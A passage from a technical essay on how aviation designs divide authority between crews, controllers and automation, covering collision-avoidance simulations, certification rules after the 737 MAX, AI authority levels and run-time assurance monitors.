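In dense random traffic, the new version still produced too many close approaches. Blom and Bakker traced them to rare runs in which a pilot took much longer than the average of 5.7 seconds to act. They increased the planned spacing from five miles to six, had the computer recheck for conflicts every 5 seconds instead of every 15, limited turns to 30 degrees and allowed more slack. These changes greatly improved the results. Even with the wind forecast wrong by 30 metres per second, the simulated rate of serious losses of separation stayed below a reference value for current operations, but the ground version did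 not perform as well as A3.

Part of the reason is that, under A3, a crew whose transmitter fails still receives other aircraft's positions and can avoid them, even though the other crews cannot detect its aircraft. A ground system that has lost the aircraft cannot help either its crew or the others, so some equipment has to be orders of magnitude more reliable in the ground version.

The final test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Blom and Bakker adjusted the design after seeing how it performed in this traffic and then tested it on the same kind of traffic. In the model, pilots and controllers also accept every proposal, and pilots always enter it correctly. Both weaknesses probably make the ground version look better than it is, yet A3 still outperformed it. The finding that A3 does better is therefore more convincing than the finding that the ground version is safe.

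### What CAVEAT adds to collision-avoidance tests

More recent work at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, focuses on the last minute before a possible collision. CAVEAT, a simulation tool built for Eurocontrol, combines the actual collision-avoidance software with models of the sensors and the pilot. Each simulated altimeter has a fixed error for the whole encounter and a smaller one that changes every second. Each simulated pilot may ignore an advisory, respond late, or pull up more or less sharply. The tool does not model an air traffic controller, so it could not reproduce the Überlingen collision.

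*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) used simulated encounters to compare TCAS II, the version in airline service, with a newer system, ACAS Xa. TCAS II follows written rules, while ACAS Xa looks up its advisories in tables that a computer has optimised in advance, using assumptions about how aircraft move and pilots respond.

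In one encounter, two aircraft in level flight cross at the same altitude and would collide without intervention. The researchers simulated this encounter once without errors and then 10,000 times for each set of added uncertainties. They counted a near collision when the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

| Assumptions | TCAS II: average vertical gap | TCAS II: near collisions | ACAS Xa: average vertical gap | ACAS Xa: near collisions |
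|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, standard pilots | 900 ft | None | 1,200 ft | None |
| Sensor errors | 783 ft | 0% | 1,061 ft | 0% |
| Sensor errors, varying pilots | 867 ft | 0% | 1,146 ft | 0% |
| The same, but pilots follow only 80% of advisories | 963 ft | 0.58% | 1,054 ft | 1.14% |

ACAS Xa has the larger average separation in every row, yet in the last row it has twice as many near collisions. With 10,000 runs each, that difference is much larger than chance would explain. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues did not establish the cause, and they warn against judging the two systems on so few encounters. But the result shows that a designer who looked only at average separation would have missed the difference in near collisions, which is more important.

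Stroeve's larger study, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, used four sets of 50,000 encounters. Pilot behaviour was usually the biggest source of near collisions, and it mattered much more than which system the aircraft carried. With perfect sensors and standard pilots, ACAS Xa was considerably better than TCAS II when aircraft were turning or changing their rate of climb.

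A slow response can also be more dangerous than no response. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly, the aircraft nearly collided. The slow pilot had just started to follow the first advisory when the system reversed it, and the other aircraft was already climbing. Simulating only prompt and unresponsive pilots would have missed the near collision.

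Stroeve also tested a common shortcut, in which analysts simulate each encounter once without errors and add a random altimeter error to the final gap. The shortcut ignores the possibility that the error changes the advisory. For encounters with turns, a full simulation raised the estimated probability of a near collision by 5.6 per cent for TCAS II and 63 per cent for ACAS Xa.

### Remote pilots

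ACAS Xu is a related system for uncrewed aircraft. It gives a remote pilot last-minute advisories and also shows which headings to avoid so that a conflict does not develop. Stroeve simulated two drones converging at 45 degrees at the same speed. One remote pilot followed this guidance after a 12-second delay. The pilot turned away, turned back towards the planned course when the guidance allowed it, and had to turn away again. The drone never got past the other one. Computer scientists call this a livelock, a situation in which both sides keep acting but neither can finish its task.

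If both pilots followed the guidance, the drones could push each other steadily away from their destinations. No aircraft collides in such a run, so an analyst who counted only near collisions would score it as a success. Shorter delays did not solve the problem. Making one drone faster solved it but added 10.6 kilometres to the distance flown.

In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) recommended a broad study of how the results depend on the remote pilot's behaviour. They also recommended guidance on returning to the route without causing new conflicts. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) had remote pilots evaluate ACAS Xu's heading bands against a system that offers a route. Trials like this can show whether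 people follow guidance as literally as the simulated pilots do.

### Comparing two assignments of authority

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a tactical controller should approve short-term instructions before they go to the crew. The eight changes to the European ground design included this one, but researchers made them together, so the results do not show what it contributed. A what-if comparison would change nothing else:

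1. Generate one set of traffic, winds and equipment failures, and save it.
2. Run it with instructions going straight to the crew.
3. Run it again with the controller's approval added, including the time it takes and the chance of a refusal.
4. Compare the outcomes encounter by encounter.

Each simulated agent should have its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise, adding one draw for the controller in one version shifts every later draw, and the two versions being compared no longer have the same pilots.

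Testing both designs on the same traffic makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 10,000 encounters produce 60 losses of separation with one design and 40 with the other, and 35 of these occur in the same encounters under both. The outcomes differ in only 25 + 5 = 30 encounters, so the difference of 20 has a standard error of about √30, or 5.5. With separate traffic samples, the standard error would be about √(60 + 40) = 10, and the same difference would be much less convincing. The gain in precision is smaller if a small change early in an encounter alters the rest of it, as sensor errors can in CAVEAT.

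The analyst should also check the controller's workload. Blom and Bakker estimated that a controller with 17 aircraft would handle about 0.3 short-term instructions a minute when the wind forecast was right, and about four a minute when it was badly wrong. They thought the higher rate might be manageable for short periods. Requiring approval would therefore add the most work when instructions are most urgent.

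### Sensitivity analysis

The analyst then varies the assumptions to see which ones change the estimated risk. In the 2011 study, Blom and Bakker varied six groups of parameters one at a time. For two aircraft meeting head-on, making the equipment ten times more reliable reduced the collision risk tenfold, while halving the crews' response times made little difference. With eight aircraft converging on one point, faster crews did reduce the risk. A parameter that has little effect in a simple encounter may therefore matter in a crowded one, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis in both. Blom and Bakker tested only faster crews, but slow pilots later caused problems in the ground design.

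A small increase in the chance of missing a conflict can have a large effect when a system checks repeatedly. In Thipphavong's model, a 20 per cent increase cut the average time between near collisions from 87 years to 45. The ground system checks for conflicts every 30 seconds for eight minutes, or 16 times. If the checks are independent, missing the conflict every time becomes about 18 times as likely (1.2¹⁶), which is enough to explain the result. But the checks may not be independent. A program that misses a conflict because it has the wrong flight plan will probably miss it again 30 seconds later, and the 87-year estimate would then be too optimistic.

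### When errors cancel and when they do not

A comparison of two designs' risks is often more reliable than the risk estimated for either. If the model generates three times too many encounters, both estimated risks are three times too high, but their ratio is still correct. The same is true of any other error that multiplies both risks by the same factor.

Errors about people often don't cancel, because designs rely on people to different degrees. Suppose that in one design the pilot flies each collision-avoidance advisory and fails to do so with probability q. In the other, the autopilot flies it and fails with probability a, with no help from the pilot. If every failure is equally dangerous,

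risk with pilot / risk with autopilot = q / a

This ratio still depends on q, although it no longer depends on the encounter rate. If a is 2 per cent and the model uses 1 per cent for q, the pilot looks twice as safe as the autopilot. But if real pilots fail 20 per cent of the time, the autopilot is ten times safer. More runs would reduce the sampling error without correcting the error in q.

The CAVEAT comparison shows a similar reversal. ACAS Xa looked better than TCAS II when the simulated pilots followed every advisory, but worse on near collisions when they followed 80 per cent of them. European radar recordings of real advisories suggest that perfect compliance is the less realistic assumption. An analyst should therefore report the value at which the ranking changes, here q = a, and use simulator trials or flight records to find out whether real pilots are above or below it.

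A shared model can also favour a design tuned to it. Stroeve suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that used the altimeter shortcut, which would explain why the full simulation raised ACAS Xa's estimated risk more than TCAS II's. If so, testing both systems with the shortcut would have favoured ACAS Xa, even with identical encounters. Stroeve proposes that the authority approving a system test it with different sensor and pilot models from those its designers used.

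## What certification rules require

A regulator must approve the design of a new airliner before it can enter service. To get that approval, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets a long list of design rules, known in the United States as Part 25. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching list, CS-25, which mostly uses the same section numbers. The three sections that most affect how a design divides work between the crew and the automation are 25.1302 on equipment the crew uses, 25.1322 on alerts and 25.1309 on system failures. None of them refers to authority conflicts or comprehensiveness by name, so an analyst has to work out how much of each property the certification evidence covers.

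### Equipment that the crew uses

Section 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR, text in force in August 2026), requires the applicant to show that a trained crew can safely perform every task associated with the equipment's intended functions, using each item alone and in combination with the others. The equipment must also behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must help crews manage the errors they are likely to make, except those caused by recklessness, malice or lapses of hand-flying skill.

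Europe introduced its version of the rule in 2007, and the United States followed in 2013. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a circular the FAA still lists as active, describes one acceptable way to comply. Under its passage on function allocation, the applicant must show that the crew can complete the tasks allocated to them, in normal and abnormal conditions, without excessive workload, and can detect failures and intervene in time.

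The applicant starts by listing what the crew has to do with each system. It then grades each feature by its novelty, its complexity and its dependence on other systems. Higher grades call for stronger evidence, of which the FAA accepts five kinds:

| Evidence | What the applicant does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Compares the feature with one already approved | Two approved features may not work together in one cockpit |
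| Design description | Supplies drawings, layouts or a design philosophy | Seldom enough alone |
| Analysis | Calculates, for example, whether pilots can see every instrument | The FAA may ask for proof that the method is valid |
| Evaluation | Has people use a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, and reports the results | The equipment may differ from the final design, and FAA officials usually do not attend |
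| Test | Has people use equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | Some failures are too dangerous to create in flight |

These trials have no pass mark because the FAA does not consider it feasible to set an acceptable error rate. It also warns that a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. The choice of pilots can also hide errors, since a manufacturer's test pilots know the design better than most airline crews do. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) addressed that choice in *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025).

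To reduce mode confusion, the FAA's circular recommends that displays identify the current mode at all times, announce changes the crew did not command, and show what the automation will do next. The MD-88 autopilot in Palmer's simulator study would have met part of this guidance, because its display did change, though too late for the captain to read it before acting. An applicant can therefore show that every mode change appears on the display without showing that the crew knows which mode is active. The circular does not call for the kind of exhaustive search that found the MD-88 fault.

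The task list also starts from the equipment. It would probably omit the orphan task of warning the controller in the earlier descent example, because no display or control was associated with that task.

The circular exempts what the FAA calls automatic systems, which run with little or no human interaction, from the requirements for predictable behaviour and a means to intervene. Digital engine controls are one example. The exemption is reasonable for controlling fuel flow, but it would be much riskier for a function like MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which also ran without any request from the crew. An applicant might argue that such a function qualifies, so a better test would be how far the function can change the flight path.

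### Alerts and overrides

Section 25.1322 ranks alerts by how quickly the crew must react. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Crews must also be able to detect and understand simultaneous alerts, such as those that occurred on the 737 MAX.

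The MAX did not have to meet all of this rule. Boeing certified it as a change to the original 737 design of the 1960s, and regulators can let a changed aircraft meet an older standard where the newer one would be impractical.

Two requirements in the autopilot rule, 25.1329, deal more directly with conflicting commands, but only those between pilot and autopilot. The autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overpowers it through the flight controls, as the crew at Nagoya tried to do in 1994. When the autopilot disconnects, pilots must also get a warning they can tell apart from every other one in the cockpit.

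### Probability targets

For 25.1309, the applicant lists the ways in which systems can fail, classifies each by its effects, and shows that the severe ones are rare enough. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* gives the numbers, as average probabilities per flight hour:

| Severity | Effect on the aircraft and occupants | Effect on the crew | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³, with no calculation needed |
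| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | Significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too overloaded to do their tasks accurately or completely | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it |

A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would total 90 million hours. A given catastrophic failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening once in that time. The FAA treats the probability limits as guidelines, and a result up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures can still count as meeting it.

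The targets cover equipment but not crew errors, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of those errors. If the analysis relies on a pilot to correct a failure, the applicant must verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indication, that pilots will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of acting successfully in time. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the correction as accomplished, which in effect sets the pilot's probability of failure to zero.

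Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilot corrects it. If the analysis counts on the correction, the fault merely adds to the pilot's work. It can then rate as major, and 10⁻⁵ per hour is acceptable. But if pilots fail to correct it with probability q, the rate of catastrophe is

10⁻⁵ × q per hour

To keep the rate within 10⁻⁹, the probability that the pilot fails, q, can be no more than one in 10,000. If one pilot in 100 fails, the rate is 100 times the limit.

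Showing that the failure rate q is so low would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical. Twenty successes in 20 trials show only that q is probably below 14 per cent. Approval of such a design therefore depends on expert judgement about pilots, however precise the figures for the equipment are.

### Changes after the 737 MAX

Boeing's assessment of MCAS rested on this kind of judgement. In a 2006 report, the NTSB had already expressed concern about safety assessments that left out failures in how people and systems interact.

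Congress responded to the two crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Several of its provisions affect how applicants must treat authority:

- Section 105 requires them to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew.
- Section 115 calls for safety assessments of significant design changes to consider effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times.
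- Section 116 requires new airliners to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps crews decide what to deal with first.

The FAA has implemented part of Section 105 through an interim policy, which it issued as a notice in November 2023 and extended in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. A draft policy described by the US Department of Transportation would also require applicants for changed airliners to list all known new and altered systems in one document at the start. That list would reveal a function like MCAS early, but without updates it would have missed Boeing's later increase in MCAS's authority.

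In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting approval, from Section 116. In return, it required further changes to the MAX, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which rewrote 25.1309, took effect on 26 September 2024. The MAX crashes influenced the rule less than its date suggests. The FAA began assigning the underlying work to expert groups in 1992 and received a consistent set of proposals in 2010, and Europe adopted the corresponding changes in January 2020. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and none of them are among the seven that the NTSB issued after the MAX crashes.

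Much of the rule concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, such as a fault in a backup that is not yet in use. Where two failures could together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must show three things. Further protection must be impractical. Once a hidden failure exists, the remaining failures must have a probability no higher than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The hidden failures themselves must have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000. A part that fails once in a million hours meets that last limit if someone checks it every 1,000 hours. (The two limits multiply to 10⁻⁸, so the overall target of 10⁻⁹ still has to be met separately.)

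The same reasoning would also apply to a person whose performance declines unnoticed, but the limits cover only equipment. For example, 25.1309 does not limit how long a lone pilot could be asleep.

The 2024 rule also improves the information available to the crew at a handover. The revised 25.671 requires an alert when the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles. It also requires an indication when the controls are near the limit of their authority, which gives the crew some notice before the automation reaches that limit.

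The FAA addressed pilot response times in the circular accompanying the rewritten 25.1309, not in the rule itself, and counts the circular as part of its continuing work on Section 115. Under the circular, applicants should consult pilots and human factors specialists, use simulators or flight tests for complex situations where necessary, and consider what happens if the crew act wrongly or not at all. Where crews may not respond in time, the applicant must determine which tasks or systems need changing. This is an improvement on assuming a prompt response. However, the circular lets applicants assume that the indications are fully available, apart from the failures being indicated. Applicants still need to test what pilots do when one fault sets off several misleading alerts, as a false sensor reading did on the MAX.

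The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) sorted the human factors recommendations made after the crashes into twelve topics, including crew assumptions, response time and representative pilots, and added 15 recommendations of its own. In December 2024 it sent *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* to the regulators of the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. Applicants do not have to follow the advice in these reports.

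### Machine learning

For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance as a substitute for testing every state. Engineers write requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify the design against them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. However, much of a machine-learned function's behaviour has no corresponding written requirement. Alves and colleagues point out that current assurance also relies on transferring authority from the automation to a person when something goes wrong, which is impossible if the automation has replaced that person.

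EASA classifies AI by how much authority the user keeps. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets out these levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
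| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

This scale is more useful than the older ten-level one because it makes the division of authority explicit, but it still describes one function at a time. A machine-learned successor to TCAS would probably be at level 1B, which leaves full authority with the user, so its level would not show that the user must obey it promptly. The older scale had the same problem. Two functions at level 2B could also issue contrary commands, and their levels would not show the conflict.

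In November 2025, EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It covers level 1 and 2 systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and includes provisions on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Consultation closed on 10 February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general provisions to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal excludes level 3, where the person has the least authority, so EASA has yet to propose rules for the hardest handover cases.

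The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop machine-learned products for aircraft and ground systems. It was still a draft in late 2025. A regulator could accept the finished standard as a means of compliance, as it does with the existing standard for aircraft software. That would settle how engineers should build and check a learned function, but not who may overrule it.

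The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan and places no requirements on applicants. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses and proceeding in small steps. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, since this can obscure the responsibility of the people who design and use it.

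Research priorities draw a similar boundary. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals within "delegated and bounded authority". It lists safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps, but it focuses on single vehicles and excludes AI for air traffic control.

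### Run-time assurance

Engineers can use a learned function without proving it correct if a simpler system can take over before the function causes harm. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a monitor checks the aircraft's behavior while the complex function flies it. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a backup that engineers have verified by ordinary methods. The standards body ASTM covers such designs in its standard practice F3269. The fighter system Auto GCAS works in much the same way, except that it monitors a pilot's flying instead of a complex function's.

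The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum height, and a learned function is descending at v = 50 feet per second. The backup needs d = 1 second to gain control and then pulls up at a = 8 feet per second squared. Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

v × d + v²/2a = 50 + 156 ≈ 206 feet

The monitor must therefore switch at least 206 feet above the minimum, or 306 feet if the altitude reading could be 100 feet too high. A larger margin is safer but interrupts the learned function more often.

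Pairing a learned function with a monitor and a backup could make certification much easier. If the learned function would endanger the aircraft once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent it once in 100,000 cases, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the learned function and the monitor share a sensor, a single failure of that sensor could cause a catastrophe.

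The switch also takes authority from one agent and gives it to another, so the designer has to test it like any other assignment:

- After the switch, every task still needs an owner. A backup that only levels the aircraft does not navigate, talk to controllers or land.
- A terrain monitor may command a climb while a traffic monitor commands a descent, so the design needs a priority rule. It also needs a rule for returning control, or the learned function may resume the same descent and trigger the monitor again.
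- The backup must be working when the monitor calls on it. A backup that has failed silently is a latent failure.
- The crew must know who is flying and what changed during the switch. If the backup will hand over to them, they also need time to understand the situation.

MCAS, though not a run-time monitor, shows that a simple function can be dangerous when it has enough authority and a false input. Also, a monitor can enforce only limits that someone has written down. It can compare a height with a minimum, but it needs information about closures to reject a diversion to a closed airport.

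### What no rule requires

Part 25 covers something of each property, and leaves out much of the evidence that the methods described earlier would supply:

| Property | Closest requirement | What applicants need not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Trained crews can do the tasks that go with their equipment (25.1302) | A list of every task in the operation, including those of controllers and technicians |
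| Freedom from conflict | A pilot can safely overpower the autopilot (25.1329) | A search through all orders of events for contrary commands from any two agents |
| Degraded capability | Severe equipment failures are rare enough (25.1309), and the minimum crew can cope with the workload if one pilot is incapacitated (25.1523) | A systematic test of people and equipment weakening together |
| Transition | Crews can recognise a failure and act in time (25.1309 guidance) | A distribution of response times, and a check that both agents agree after the handover |

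The largest gap in the rules is between the aircraft and the ground. Part 25 applies to the aircraft, and the FAA's circular on crew equipment excludes training and most procedures. Air traffic control providers work under other rules. In Europe, Regulation 2017/373 comes closest to a whole-system requirement. It requires a provider that changes its equipment, procedures or staffing to assess the change, including how the altered parts interact with the rest of the operation. A rule like this would have required an assessment of the maintenance at Zurich before the Überlingen collision.

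Even so, the provider assesses its own change and the manufacturer assesses its own aircraft. No rule in either set requires a single analysis of the aircraft, its crew and air traffic control together. Both assessments can therefore omit the case where a controller's order contradicts a cockpit advisory. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extends formal hazard management to more companies, but each manages the hazards of its own operation. By the test Lacher and colleagues proposed, the joint analysis still needs one accountable owner.

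### The objections of cost and unvalidated models

Regulators are under pressure to require less. Approving a new airliner can take years, and in June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to speed up the process and bring its rules closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). The proposal would write frequently used approvals into Part 25 itself (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). In October, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*).

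In comments on the 2024 rule, Garmin warned that a proposed limit on latent failures could force companies to redesign conventional systems and pay for long negotiations with the FAA. Almost every organisation that commented asked for closer alignment with Europe. The FAA moved the limit into guidance and matched the European text more closely. It then judged the extra cost minimal, because manufacturers already had to meet the European version. A new requirement for whole-system evidence would therefore cost manufacturers much less if the FAA and its European counterpart both adopted it.

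The cost also depends on the method. A table of tasks and a list of command combinations mainly take expert time, and Rushby's search of the MD-88 model took a fraction of a second once the model existed. Simulator trials and models of a whole operation are far more expensive. Regulators could reserve those for designs that change who has authority, as they already ask for stronger evidence when a cockpit feature is new or complex. The 20-month US grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more than such an analysis would have, but that case is chosen in hindsight, and most analyses will cost money without preventing a disaster.

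The objection about human models is harder to answer, because the FAA itself holds that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors. An applicant could choose assumptions about pilots that make a simulated accident rate meet the target, and a regulator would have little basis for rejecting them. In the Überlingen model, for example, the collision rate depended on how the modellers represented one controller's attention.

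However, the present rules already rely on a model of human performance. An analysis that treats a pilot's correction as accomplished uses a very simple model, in which the pilot never fails. This assumption can go almost unnoticed in the paperwork. The alternative is a more detailed model that reviewers can challenge.

A regulator could ask for the detailed model without accepting its accident rate. The applicant could be required to use the model to find dangerous combinations and timings, then confirm the important ones in trials with representative crews, starting from the underlying fault. For each pilot correction that the safety case relies on, the applicant would also state how often pilots could fail to make it before the design missed its target. In the example above, that limit is one time in 10,000. No trial could confirm that pilots fail so rarely, so the applicant would have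 to add protection or defend the assumption openly.
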